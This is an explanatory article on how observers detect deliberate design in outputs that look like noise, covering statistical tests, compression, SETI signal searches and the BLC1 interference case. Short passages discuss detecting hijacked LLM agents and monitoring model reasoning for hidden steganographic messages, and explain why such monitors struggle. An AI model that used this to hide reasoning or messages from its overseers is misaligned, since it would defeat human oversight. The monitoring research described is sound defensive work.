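# Can a Weaker Observer Detect Design in Outputs Made to Look Like Noise?

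## What it takes to detect design, and what makes an observer weak

Detecting design means working out whether someone shaped an output for a purpose. Codebreakers do this with intercepted messages, and astronomers do it with radio signals that might come from alien technology. People who oversee AI systems have recently started doing it too, because text from those systems can carry patterns that readers don't see. Design is hard to detect when the output looks like noise, as a well-encrypted message does to anyone without the key. Here, the *observer* is whoever examines an output to decide whether someone shaped it. A *weaker observer* is one who lacks the producer's key, code or computing power, has few outputs to examine, has no access to the producer, or does not know what natural outputs look like.

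Here are two strings of digits. One is random and the other is a message.

- String A: 10097 32533 76520 13586
- String B: 67826 32950 29258 80706

String A is the start of the RAND Corporation's table of a million random digits, as reproduced on *Random numbers*, a page in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. String B is "meet at noon" in cipher. Each letter was written as its two-digit place in the alphabet (M is 13, E is 05), and digits 26 to 45 of the same RAND table were then added digit by digit without carrying. Soviet cipher clerks added their key digits this way, so that 8 plus 6 made 4, as Smithsonian Magazine's *How to Cipher Like a Soviet* explains.

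An observer who has the RAND book and thinks to try it can subtract those digits and read the message. If the sender had instead used a *one-time pad*, a key of random digits that is kept secret and never reused, no observer could do better than guess whether String B contained a message. Adding a random digit to any digit gives a random digit, so String B would be exactly as likely to appear with a message as without one.

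### Structure, purpose and meaning

Whether a string has any structure, whether someone put the structure there for a purpose, and what it says are separate questions, and an observer can answer one without answering the others. The Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a short history from the US National Security Agency, describes the American effort to read Soviet cables of the 1940s, which clerks had put into code and then enciphered with one-time pads. Nobody doubted that the cables had a purpose, since Soviet officials were paying to send them, but nobody made a serious attempt to read them before February 1943 because the system looked unbreakable. That October, a team under Lieutenant Richard Hallock found clues that some stretches of key had been used more than once. The team had found structure but still could not read the cables, and it was February 1946 before Meredith Gardner read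 the first message. Over the whole project, analysts read all or part of only about 3,000 of the many thousands of cables.

No one had designed the structure that Hallock's team found, either. Under pressure from the German advance on Moscow, the company that made the KGB's pads took a shortcut and produced about 35,000 pages of duplicate key, which made the cables vulnerable.

So an observer can be sure that an output has a purpose without seeing any structure in it, or can find structure that nobody intended. Defining purpose is itself difficult. Statistics helps most with detecting structure, but only if the observer can specify what an output without structure would look like.

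### Choosing between two distributions

The *natural distribution* P gives the probability of every possible output when nobody has deliberately hidden anything. The engineered distribution is Q. Given an output x, the observer either accepts the null hypothesis that x came from P or flags x as engineered. Flagging a natural output is a *false alarm*, and the share of engineered outputs that the observer flags is the test's *power*. A test has to be judged on both its false alarm rate and its power, because a test that flags everything has perfect power but also flags every natural output.

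Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, began with the similar problem of whether stars that appear close together in the sky form a system or merely line up by chance. They argued that a small probability under "chance" proves nothing about one particular group of stars, because every exact arrangement is improbable. (String A had the same one chance in 10^20 of coming up as every other string of twenty digits.) But a test can offer a rule of behaviour with known error rates. Whoever follows it will raise false alarms no more than, say, once in a hundred times, and will catch the real cases as often as possible.

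The *likelihood ratio* of an output x is Q(x)/P(x), its probability under design divided by its probability under nature. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the most powerful test with a given false-alarm rate flags the outputs whose likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold k.

Flagging an output x adds P(x) to the false-alarm rate and Q(x) to the power. Suppose a rival list has the same false-alarm rate as the likelihood-ratio list. If we remove the outputs that appear on both, what remains of each list still contributes equally to the false-alarm rate. But each output left on the likelihood-ratio list adds at least k times as much to the power as to the false-alarm rate, and each output left on the rival adds at most k times as much, so the rival cannot have more power. With a proper one-time pad, the ratio is 1 for every string, so the power of any list equals its false-alarm rate.

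The *total variation distance* between P and Q limits how well any test can do. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of outputs. Since a test flags a set of outputs, its power can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most this distance. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, apply this bound to telling machine text from human text and note that a likelihood-ratio test reaches it. If the distance is 0.1, no test with a 1% false-alarm rate can have more than 11% power.

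The bound is harder to use in the other direction, to infer the distance from a detector's accuracy. The best possible accuracy on an even mix is (1 + distance)/2, so a detector that is right 60% of the time proves a distance of at least 0.2. But a detector's failure doesn't prove that the distance is small. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) points out that the detector may simply be poor.

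Most published results instead report the *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots power against false alarms as the threshold moves. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) interpret it as the chance that a detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one. They took a reader's five-point ratings of brain scans from 51 diseased and 58 healthy patients and compared all 2,958 pairs with one scan from each group. Counting a correct ordering as one and a tie as a half gave an AUC of 0.893. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Total variation also limits the AUC, and a distance of 0.1 allows about 0.6 at best from a single output.

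### How evidence adds up

Observers often have more than one output. If the outputs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply and the logarithms of the ratios add. The average of that logarithm when the outputs really do come from Q is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)),

which measures how much evidence of design each sample brings on average. For a fixed power, the false-alarm rate of the best test shrinks roughly like e^(−nD) after n samples.

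If a coin lands one way 51% of the time, each toss that goes that way multiplies the likelihood ratio against a fair coin by 1.02, and each toss that goes the other way multiplies it by 0.98. These nearly cancel, so the log-likelihood ratio grows by an average of only 0.0002 per toss. Over n tosses, the bias produces an expected surplus of 0.01n over an even split, while chance scatters the count with a standard deviation of half the square root of n. The expected surplus reaches three standard deviations at n = 22,500, where the expected count is 11,475, against 11,250 for a fair coin. At that point, half of all such coins will still fall short of the three-deviation threshold by chance. An observer who wants to catch about 98% of them at the same threshold needs 62,500 tosses. Halving the bias quadruples the number of tosses needed in each case.

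A physical model of tossing predicts that a coin will land on the side it started from about 51% of the time, because it wobbles in the air. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 tosses by 48 people, of which 178,079, or 50.8%, landed on the starting side. That is about nine standard deviations above an even split, though nobody designed the bias. Heads came up 50.01% of the time, so an observer who counted only heads would have called the coins fair, however long the tossing went on. Karl Pearson's 24,000 tosses in the nineteenth century could not have exposed the effect because the record left out the starting side, which hid the structure about as well as a missing key would.

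According to Chakraborty and colleagues, a detector needs on the order of 1/δ² samples, where δ is the total variation distance for one sample. That is true of the coin and other hard cases, but some cases need far fewer. A source that matches nature 99% of the time and otherwise emits something nature never produces also has a δ of 0.01, yet a hundred or so samples will usually be enough, since one impossible output is proof. Neyman and Pearson made the same allowance in a footnote, noting that someone who draws a black ball from a bag knows for certain that the bag held one. The number of samples needed therefore depends heavily on whether the producer ever emits something outside the natural range.

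### When design is rare

At 22,500 tosses, the typical likelihood ratio in favour of the biased coin is about 90. Even a ratio that large is not decisive if biased coins are rare.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* uses the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the same rates applied to a million outputs, 100 would be engineered, and the test would flag 99 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 natural ones, or 9,999. About 1% of the 10,098 flags would be correct.

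Raising the test's power barely helps this observer. Even if the test caught all 100 engineered outputs, only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half of them correct. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for software that detects computer break-ins. If two of 100,000 daily events are intrusions, even a detector that catches both needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

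AUC reflects none of this, because it does not depend on how common the engineered outputs are. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors of AI agents acting on an attacker's planted instructions. One detector had an AUC of 0.879 but raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions contained attacks. They also audited eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. An observer who expects one case in a thousand can learn little from those evaluations about what share of alarms would be false.

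### What a weaker observer lacks

So far we have assumed that the observer knows P and Q and can compute both. Real observers are limited in some way, and the kind of limitation matters because fixing one often does nothing for another.

With String B, the observer lacks the key and has to average over every key the sender might have used, which can turn Q into P. More computing power would not help against a properly used one-time pad, but obtaining the key would, as would a mistake by the sender. Genevieve Feinstein found such a mistake in the Venona traffic in November 1944. The Soviets were sending groups of key unencrypted, which let analysts work out which messages used the same key page.

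A shortage of computing power is a different kind of limit. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the same object can look random or structured depending on how much computation the observer can do. Their standard example is *pseudorandom* output, which a short deterministic rule generates from a secret seed. No feasible test can tell it from random output without that seed. The total variation distance between the two can still be close to 1, because the rule can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible strings. An observer with unlimited computing power could then detect the design almost every time, but a computationally limited one cannot come close. A faster algorithm or the seed would help the limited observer, but more strings would not.

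An observer who lacks only samples can solve the problem by collecting more, provided that P and Q differ at all. Chakraborty and colleagues use this point to argue against pessimism about detecting machine text. One post from a social media account may be too little to classify, but an account usually has many posts. The Venona analysts needed many messages for a different reason, because they could spot a duplicated page of key only by comparing two messages.

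An observer with access to the producer can learn Q by asking for more outputs or by choosing the inputs. Garland notes that the builder of an AI-text detector has this advantage, since anyone can query the AI system. An observer without access, such as an astronomer with a strange signal, must guess at Q, and the lemma gives no single test that is best for every possible Q. The best test for a 51% coin is the worst for a 49% coin, so an observer who does not know the direction of the bias has to test both tails, which reduces the test's power.

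Finally, an observer may not know P, and neither better detectors nor more computing will fix that. Garland gives the example of a university that checks essays for AI writing. There is no single human distribution, because each student writes differently, and the marker has not seen this student's prose before. If a tenth of students write in a way that lies within a distance of 0.05 of AI output, any detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 7.5% of honest essays on average. If the university insists on a false-alarm rate below 1% for every student, and the student nearest to AI output is at that same distance, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. Garland chose these inputs for illustration and nobody has measured the real ones, though one study found that seven widely used detectors misclassified 61.3% of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated.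 Several submissions from the same student would help, because they reveal that student's own P, and so would drafts and an oral defence.

People who monitor AI reasoning are worse off than the university. Language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a monitor may want to know whether that text hides a message. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) observe that the usual methods compare a suspect text with known innocent ones, but collecting innocent reasoning requires already knowing which reasoning is innocent. Odd wording is a poor guide because training can produce it harmlessly, and text with hidden content can read normally. Reasoning styles also vary between models, so a P learned from one may not fit the next. Anwar and colleagues propose doing without P and instead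 comparing how much the text helps a reader who can decode it with how much it helps an equally capable reader who cannot.

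## Why efficiently coded signals resemble noise

String B looked random because the sender had added secret random digits. But a message can also look random without any secret, because the sender wanted to keep it short. *Pulsar Positioning System* (2017), which proposes looking for engineered navigation signals among pulsars (spinning stars that emit regular pulses), mentions this as a general objection to searching for alien signals. Civilisations that communicate efficiently would compress their messages, and compressed messages look random. The objection is right about ideal codes but much weaker for signals that someone has to transmit and receive.

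### Patterns are wasted bits

The argument goes back to Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s. If a reader can predict the next symbol of a message better than chance, the sender could have used the same prediction to shorten the message, by giving likely symbols short codes and unlikely symbols long ones. So if no code could make the message shorter on average, the reader can't predict the next symbol better than chance.

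Suppose a source emits four symbols, A, B, C and D, independently with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The obvious code uses two bits per symbol: 00, 01, 10 and 11. An observer who has never seen this code can still distinguish its output from fair coin flips by counting. The first bit of each pair is 0 whenever the symbol is A or B, which is three quarters of the time, whereas a fair coin would give 0 half the time.

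Now suppose that the sender codes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends. The average length is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits,

and the pattern has gone. The first bit of a codeword is 0 only for A, so it is 0 half the time. If it is 1, the symbol must be B, C or D, and B is as likely as the other two together, so the next bit is also 0 half the time. After 11, C and D are equally likely. Whatever came before, the next bit is a fair coin flip.

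No code can average fewer than 1.75 bits per symbol for this source, because that is its *entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p, Shannon's measure of the information in each symbol. The two-bit code uses 0.25 bits more than this, and that excess equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its output from fair coin flips, which is the average evidence each symbol gives the observer. Forty symbols therefore supply ten bits of evidence on average, a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 in favour of a message. The shorter code's output has zero divergence from fair coin flips, so it supplies no evidence however many symbols are sent.

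The same holds for any source, as long as natural outputs look like fair coin flips. A string of n bits with entropy H diverges from coin flips by n − H bits, which is both the amount the sender wastes and the amount the observer can learn.

The example is unusually tidy because all its probabilities are powers of one half. A source that emits X nine times in ten and Y otherwise has an entropy of only 0.47 bits per symbol, but a code that handles one symbol at a time needs a whole bit for each. Coding the symbols in pairs lowers the average to 0.645 bits per symbol. The most common pair, XX, gets the codeword 0, and 81% of codewords are that single bit, so a lot of pattern remains. Longer blocks get closer to 0.47 bits without reaching it, but they add delay and require a larger codebook.

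The sender also has to know the source well. If the four symbols in the first example became equally common, the previously perfect code would average 2.25 bits per symbol, and three quarters of the codewords sent would begin with 1. Real compression programs use rough models of text or pictures. No general procedure finds the shortest program that prints a given string (the length of that program is the string's *Kolmogorov complexity*), so some structure will usually remain in the output, whether or not an observer can find it.

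Anyone who works out the code can read a compressed message, so compression is not encryption. But working out an ideal code would not prove that there was a message. If an observer decodes real coin flips using the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 for A, B, C and D, A comes out half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth each, just as they would from the real source. Knowing the code helps an observer tell a message from noise only if the decoded symbols have further structure that the code did not exploit, as they usually do in real messages. For example, a code based only on letter frequencies can make English look fairly random, but decoding the result recovers English words, whereas decoding coin flips produces gibberish with roughly the letter frequencies of English.

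### Light with a fixed energy budget

*The physical limits of communication* (Lachmann, Newman and Moore, 2004) extends Shannon's argument to light and radio waves, where a sender has to save energy as well as symbols. The paper gives a short derivation of the claim in its subtitle, that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from noise".

Imagine a sealed tube with perfectly reflecting walls, and a sender who can set up any state of light inside it. The sender and receiver agree on which message each state stands for, and the sender hands over the whole tube. If the sender uses state i with probability p_i, the tube carries information S = −Σ p_i log p_i on average. Without an energy limit the sender would do best to use all the available states equally often. But states with more photons, or more energetic ones, cost more, and the sender has a fixed average budget. Maximising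 S within that budget gives

p_i = e^(−E_i/T) / Z,

where E_i is the energy of state i, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and the constant T depends on the budget. Each extra unit of energy makes a state rarer by the same factor. The four-symbol code has the same form with bits in place of energy, since each extra bit in a codeword goes with a halving of the symbol's probability.

S has the same form as thermodynamic entropy, and the same maximisation describes light in equilibrium with its surroundings at temperature T (measured in units of energy). Over many messages, the sender who uses the tube most efficiently therefore fills it with photons distributed like those of thermal radiation. A state whose photons each have energy ε holds on average 1/(e^(ε/T) − 1) of them.

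The last step is to open one end of the tube and let the light travel to the receiver. The number of states that send photons in the right direction grows as ε², and each photon carries energy ε, so the energy arriving at photon energy ε is proportional to

ε³ / (e^(ε/T) − 1).

This is the *black-body spectrum*, the light a perfect radiator emits because it is hot. Most astronomical bodies emit something close to it. No other transmission from the same volume could carry more information for the same energy. If one did, running it backwards would trap it in the tube and exceed the maximum established in the previous step.

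The result applies to a receiver who does not know the format. According to Lachmann and colleagues, such a receiver could not find a pattern even by looking within a narrow band of frequencies or breaking the signal down in some other way, because any such regularity would mean that the encoding was less than optimal. They describe the argument as a thought experiment, which sets an upper limit without showing how to build a transmitter that reaches it.

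Even at the limit, a signal with a black-body spectrum may have an unnatural temperature. The fourth power of the temperature is proportional to the power received and to the square of the distance between the antennas, and inversely proportional to the area of each antenna. For two one-square-metre antennas a metre apart, with one watt received, the maximum rate is 1.61 × 10²¹ bits per second and the temperature is about 86 kelvin. If the same antennas were a light year apart and the power received were still one watt, the temperature would be about 8 billion kelvin, far hotter than the surface of any ordinary star. Much larger antennas or much less power would lower it. But an observer who could not distinguish the shape of the spectrum from a natural one might still find such a high temperature suspicious.

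The black-body result also requires the sender to encode information in the direction of the photons, which most receivers cannot measure precisely enough to read. If the sender uses only energy, timing and polarisation, the best spectrum is proportional to ε/(e^(ε/T) − 1), and the limit for one watt falls to 2.03 × 10¹⁷ bits per second. The same spectrum is best for a broadcast, when the sender does not know where the receivers are. Lachmann, Newman and Moore call it a one-dimensional black body, and in the 1999 preprint of their paper they added that it is easy to tell from the ordinary kind. At low photon energies, doubling the energy quadruples the intensity of an ordinary black body but leaves the one-dimensional spectrum level. An ideal broadcast would therefore not look like starlight, even to an observer who could not decode it.

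### When power or bandwidth is scarce

Lachmann and colleagues assumed a channel without noise. Real radio signals have to compete with background noise, and what an efficient signal looks like then depends on what the sender is short of. Shannon's formula for the highest reliable data rate over a channel with Gaussian noise is

C = W log₂(1 + P/(NW)),

where W is the bandwidth, P the signal power received and N the noise power per unit of bandwidth. A sender can reach the same rate with more power in a narrow band or with less power in a wide one. As the band widens, the rate for a given power climbs towards a ceiling of 1.44 P/N.

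Signalling between stars takes enormous transmitted power because of the distances. Messerschmitt (2013), in *End-to-end interstellar communication system design for power efficiency*, therefore argues that the sender should get as much information as possible out of each unit of energy and use bandwidth freely. Mobile phone networks conserve bandwidth instead, because they have to share a crowded spectrum.

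Messerschmitt recommends concentrating the signal's energy in separate bundles instead of spreading it faintly across a wide band. Each bundle conveys information by where it falls, not by its amplitude or phase. If the sender can choose among 1,024 frequencies, a single bundle at one of them carries ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the other 1,023 frequencies stay empty. With twice as many frequencies, the same bundle would carry eleven bits. Messerschmitt also makes the bundles sparse in time, so most of the time there is nothing to receive at any frequency.

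An observer can see the bursts in such a signal even if the message is perfectly compressed and nobody without the code can predict where the next one will fall. The intended receiver has to distinguish each burst from the noise at 1,023 other frequencies. In a simple receiver that measures the energy at each frequency, noise exceeds fourteen times its average with probability e⁻¹⁴, or slightly less than one in a million, so a burst comfortably above that level will rarely be confused with noise. Any observer with an equally good antenna in the beam and a filter that roughly suits the burst could also see it. On a plot of frequency against time, the signal would appear as isolated bright points, whereas black-body radiation would appear as a continuous glow.

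According to Messerschmitt, such signals have the same signature as the "false alarms" in existing radio searches, so an astronomer who discards every burst that fails to repeat at the same frequency would discard these too. Such a search assumes the wrong Q.

Messerschmitt and Lachmann both start from limited energy, but Messerschmitt's 2013 design also assumes noise and plentiful bandwidth, which lead to a signal that looks quite different from heat. The design therefore does not fit the description in *Listening to the Standard Candles* (Guillochon, 2026), which cites Messerschmitt's work on power efficiency as reaching a conclusion that corresponds to the black-body result.

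Whether an efficient signal resembles noise also depends on how the transmitter is limited. Guillochon notes that if the noise is Gaussian and the limit is on average power, the input that reaches the highest data rate is also Gaussian. A sender who fills a limited band as efficiently as possible therefore produces something like extra background noise. But if the limit is on maximum amplitude, the best input takes only a few distinct levels, and an observer with precise enough measurements could notice them even if their sequence was unpredictable.

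*Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) looks for the fastest link that real optics allow. Using more wavelengths lets each photon carry more bits, but longer wavelengths spread out more, so fewer photons reach the receiver. This trade-off favours a narrow band of X-rays, and the paper recommends searching for narrow-band emission aimed at Earth with photon energies of 0.5 to 2 keV. The spectrum of such a signal would be very different from that of a black body.

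### What a working link adds back

Under the four-symbol code, the message ABC becomes 010110. If noise flips the first bit, the receiver gets 110110, which decodes to CC. The receiver cannot tell from this string that a bit was flipped, because in a code without redundancy every string is a valid message. Senders on noisy links therefore compress the message and then add redundancy designed to help the receiver find and correct errors.

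The simplest form of error-detecting redundancy is a parity bit. After every seven bits, the sender adds an eighth that makes the number of 1s in the block even. A block of coin flips has an even number of 1s half the time, so twenty even blocks in a row would occur by chance only about once in a million tries. An observer who doesn't know the block length can try every length up to 100 bits and every starting point, for a total of 5,050 tests. Thirteen more blocks are enough to offset the added chance of a false alarm. The test works whatever the message contains and however well the sender compressed it.

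Noise makes the observer's job harder. If it flips 5% of the bits, about 71.5% of the eight-bit blocks still have even parity, and the observer needs about 50 blocks for the expected count to reach three standard deviations above an even split. If each parity bit covered 100 bits instead, the excess over one half would shrink to about 0.0013 percentage points, and the observer would need some 13 billion blocks. But a check that noise weakens this much is, on its own, of little use to the intended receiver either. Many modern codes use checks that each cover only a few bits, scattered across a long block. The observer then has to find out which bits belong together, and is limited more by computing power than by a shortage of data.

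Receivers also need to know when each symbol starts. Senders usually transmit at a steady rate to make this possible, which creates a regularity whatever the symbols are. Files and data packets begin with headers that repeat the same bits each time so that software can recognise them. A sender could compress or disguise some of this, but a sender and receiver that fall out of sync need something predictable to resynchronise.

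*X-ray And γ-ray Beam Interstellar Communication And Implications For SETI* (Cowing, 2026) summarises a simulation in which researchers turned the raw bits of digital files into on-off pulses of X-rays or gamma rays and fed the pulses to a model of a detector. They used JPEG images to stand in for alien messages because JPEG files are compressed. They found that the information content of the detector's output differed clearly from that of random noise, even when the detector was so slow that it blurred many pulses together, as long as the signal lasted at least several times the detector's response time.

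This doesn't contradict Shannon, because neither the files nor the pulses were ideal. Every JPEG file starts with the same two bytes. Within the image data, the format also requires every byte of eight ones to be followed by a byte of eight zeros, so that software doesn't mistake the data for an instruction. That pair can appear hundreds of times in a 100,000-byte JPEG, but should appear only once or twice in 100,000 random bytes.

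The pulses may have mattered more than the JPEG files. Suppose a detector counts an average of ten photons per time slot when the beam is on and none when it is off, and the beam is on half the time. The overall average is five photons per slot. A steady source of the same average brightness would give counts with a variance of 5, but the pulsed beam gives a variance of 30, even if the bits are perfectly random. Sending random bits through the same simulated pulses would show how much of the difference came from the JPEGs. Comparing the pulses with natural sources that flicker would also be a harder test, since astronomers can't assume a natural source is steady.

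The measure has a similar limitation. The simulation used relative entropy and a "normalized information content". *The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. IV* (2015) had already defined a measure of that name, also based on relative entropy. It runs from 0 for a constant signal to 1 for a uniformly random one, and simple signals meant to attract attention fall in between. The paper's example of a natural source close to the maximum is KIC 1255b, a planet that seems to be evaporating and blocks an irregular amount of its star's light on each orbit. An information-rich message could score as high, so an observer cannot tell from a score near 1 whether the source is natural or a message. A difference in scores between pulses and noise therefore has to come from something other than perfect compression.

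### Clues that compression leaves

Some senders have no reason to be efficient. *Pulsar Positioning System* answers its own objection by noting that navigation signals serve a different purpose from private messages and are more regular. People who want strangers to notice a message also leave redundancy in it deliberately. The Arecibo message, which astronomers beamed into space in the 1970s, consists of 1,679 bits that form simple pictures when arranged in a grid of 73 by 23. *Local Compositional Complexity* uses the message to test a method for recognising messages in unknown formats, and notes that the pictures break up if the grid has the wrong proportions. It also argues that an observer who assumed nothing about a message's structure would face an impossible task, since any string of bits could then have any meaning.

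Perfect compression removes redundancy as a clue, but the signal still has a source, a time and an energy, which can leave other clues. Guillochon's search tested an old proposal that a civilisation could send messages by making a pulsating star brighten slightly early on chosen cycles. Guillochon acknowledges that a perfectly compressed message would pass every test for patterns in the timing, but the early pulses would still make the star's timing more erratic. The search could detect repeating codes that advanced the pulses by roughly 118 to 197 seconds. Advances of that size would multiply the timing scatter of a quiet star, normally 20 to 40 seconds, by about two to five, and the star would stand out from others of its type.

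Guillochon did not make that comparison between stars, so the search would have missed such a message. The comparison would also fail if the sender used much smaller advances, because the star's own irregularity would hide them. Detection depends on how well the observer knows the normal scatter for that type of star, which is part of the natural distribution P and is independent of the code.

A signal's location can be even stronger evidence of design. *Possibilities for SETI at High Energy* (2025) points out that an X-ray beam could carry changes in timing or frequency too fine for present detectors to resolve, so astronomers could not record the message. They could still detect the burst if it was pointed at them. A microsecond flash of X-rays from an object near Earth would be very hard to explain as natural, even if its contents looked random.

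## How searches for alien technology tell artificial signals from natural ones

An astronomer who picks up a strange signal may observe it only once. In *Limits of Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, George, Chen and Varshney (2021) treat deciding whether such a signal is artificial as a choice between the two distributions introduced earlier, P for natural processes and Q for engineered ones. They also argue that announcing one's existence takes much less power than sending a long message, because the observer only has to decide whether the signal is artificial.

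One example is a civilisation that announces itself by dropping extra meteors into the atmosphere. If an average of three natural meteors fall at random in a given interval, an observer who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate can flag any interval with nine or more. If the average is six, the threshold rises to thirteen, and the civilisation has to send more meteors. The observer can't set either threshold without knowing how many meteors normally fall. Radio astronomers have mostly avoided this problem by looking for signals that, as far as anyone knows, nature never produces.

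### Why narrow signals count as artificial

The standard *technosignature*, or observable sign of technology beyond Earth, is a radio signal only a few hertz wide. *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)* (Garrett, 2026) reports that the narrowest natural features come from masers, clouds of gas that amplify microwaves much as a laser amplifies light. Even masers show no structure finer than about 500 Hz.

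Natural sources emit over a broad range of frequencies because their atoms and molecules move at different speeds, and each one's motion shifts its frequency slightly. For emission from hydrogen at 1,420 MHz to be only 4 Hz wide, the atoms' speeds along the line of sight would have to agree to within about 0.8 metres per second. In hydrogen at 100 kelvin, they typically differ by about a kilometre per second. An engineer can easily build an oscillator that produces a narrower signal. A narrow signal is also easy to detect because all its power falls in one channel, where only that channel's noise can obscure it.

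The criterion is reliable only if astronomers have not overlooked a natural process that can also meet it. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, mentions a 2024 proposal that cold hydrogen clouds could produce narrowband signals near 1,420 MHz, which might explain the "Wow! signal" of 1977. However, the telescope that recorded it had channels 10 kHz wide, so nobody knows whether the signal was narrow enough to meet the modern criterion.

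A signal a few hertz wide is therefore strong evidence of technology. The technology is nearly always human, though, and most of the work in a radio search goes into showing that a signal came from a human source.

### Ruling out human interference

Astronomers usually check first whether a signal's frequency drifts. A transmitter on another planet accelerates relative to the telescope, so the frequency received from it should change steadily. The Earth's rotation alone can cause a drift of up to about 0.11 Hz per second at 982 MHz. Signals from transmitters fixed to the ground near the telescope don't drift, so search software discards signals that stay at one frequency. It would also discard an alien signal if the sender had corrected for the Earth's motion.

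Searches next check whether a signal comes from the direction of the star. Breakthrough Listen, the largest current search programme, typically points a telescope at a star for five minutes and then away from it for five minutes, and does this three times. A signal from the star should appear only while the telescope points at it. Interference leaks into the telescope from the side, so it usually appears in all the scans.

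*A Novel Technosignature Search in the Breakthrough Listen Green Bank Telescope Archive* (Painter, Croft and colleagues, 2024) applied both checks to 3,165 hours of observations of 2,623 stars. The team divided the spectrum into blocks 2.86 kHz wide and found 24,368,715 blocks with a strong peak in at least two of the three scans on target. For each scan they then calculated the kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values dominate the data, which is close to zero for pure noise and higher when a block contains a bright line. Only 175,160 blocks had high kurtosis on target and low kurtosis in every scan off target. The team discarded signals that didn't drift, along with brief or very broad flashes, then inspected the remaining 14,168 by eye and kept 75.

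Painter and colleagues then compared the remaining signals with signals from other observations. One candidate, from the star GJ 412B, was at about 1,151.94 MHz. A month earlier, while pointing at a different star, the telescope had recorded a similar signal only 12 kHz away that drifted at exactly the same rate. Transmitters in two planetary systems would be very unlikely to match so closely. They concluded that all 75 signals were probably interference.

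So many signals passed the direction check partly because there was so much interference. An interfering signal that came and went at random and was visible half the time would match the on-off pattern of six scans once in 64 tries. Some interference may match more often. Painter and colleagues suspect that navigation satellites cause interference roughly every ten minutes, which is also how often the telescope returned to its target.

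The search could also have missed real signals. The team excluded about a fifth of the frequency range because it had so much interference, and a real signal in the same block as interference would have failed the test. Within those limits, they estimate that fewer than 1% of the stars have a transmitter pointed at us that is more than about 0.3 times as bright as the Arecibo radar, once the most powerful on Earth.

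### The signal from Proxima Centauri

On 29 April 2019, Breakthrough Listen recorded a signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. It warranted more investigation than any signal the programme had found before. In *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) traced it to human interference.

The signal, known as BLC1, lasted five hours at a frequency of about 982.002 MHz and was less than 4 Hz wide. Its frequency drifted by about 0.03 Hz per second at first, and the drift slowed smoothly, as it might if the transmitter were on a rotating or orbiting body. The signal appeared in five half-hour scans of the star but not in the scans between them. The last off-target scan contained a faint trace near the same frequency, but the trace didn't drift, and the team considered it inconclusive.

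Sheikh and colleagues compared BLC1's frequency drift with that of vehicles, aircraft, satellites and space probes. Anything on the ground or in the air moving fast enough to cause the drift would not have stayed in range for five hours, and the drift of satellites varied too quickly. BLC1 also did not match the drift that the Earth's motion would give a steady transmitter in that direction, although the motion of a planet around Proxima Centauri could have produced a drift of roughly the right size. Among human sources, that left electronics whose frequency wanders with temperature, voltage or age. Such electronics are common and can occasionally imitate a moving transmitter, so the drift check could not show where BLC1 came from.

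The direction check was weaker than usual. The Parkes telescope in Australia was mainly watching the star for flares, so it spent 30 minutes at a time on the star and only five on each reference source. Most of the reference sources were quasars, whose strong radio emission adds noise. The shorter time and added noise made the off-target scans about three times less sensitive. But BLC1 averaged 18 times the noise level, so a steady signal should still have appeared off target at about six times the noise, and it did not.

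BLC1 also matched no known interference. The Australian authorities had no transmitter registered at that frequency, which is in a band reserved for aircraft. A search through signals that the software had already rejected showed that BLC1 was interference. At the same time as BLC1, 111 other signals had drifted in proportion to their frequency, and 36 of them had shapes strikingly similar to BLC1's. Another 27 were mirror images that drifted down in frequency as BLC1 drifted up. All 63 also appeared when the telescope was pointed away from the target, so they were interference.

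The pattern of frequencies suggested that the signals came from mixing in an electronic circuit. When signals mix, they generate weaker signals at sums and differences of their multiples. If one of the originals drifts, the sums drift with it and the differences can drift the other way, which would account for the mirror images. BLC1 and three lookalikes, near 712, 856 and 1,062 MHz, were separated by multiples of 2.000004 MHz, about what a 2 MHz clock in digital equipment would produce. Mixing also explains how a signal could appear in the aircraft band without anyone transmitting there. Sheikh and colleagues did not identify the device.

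The team learned less from repetition. They found fainter signals like BLC1 on five other days, and three of these definitely appeared off target. When they observed Proxima Centauri again in November 2020, and for 12 hours a day over five days in 2021, they found nothing within 2 kHz of the original frequency. That alone would not have ruled out aliens, because a transmitter can be switched off. Earlier searches had relied heavily on repeat observations alone, but the team proposed a ten-step checklist in which observing the target again is only the last step.

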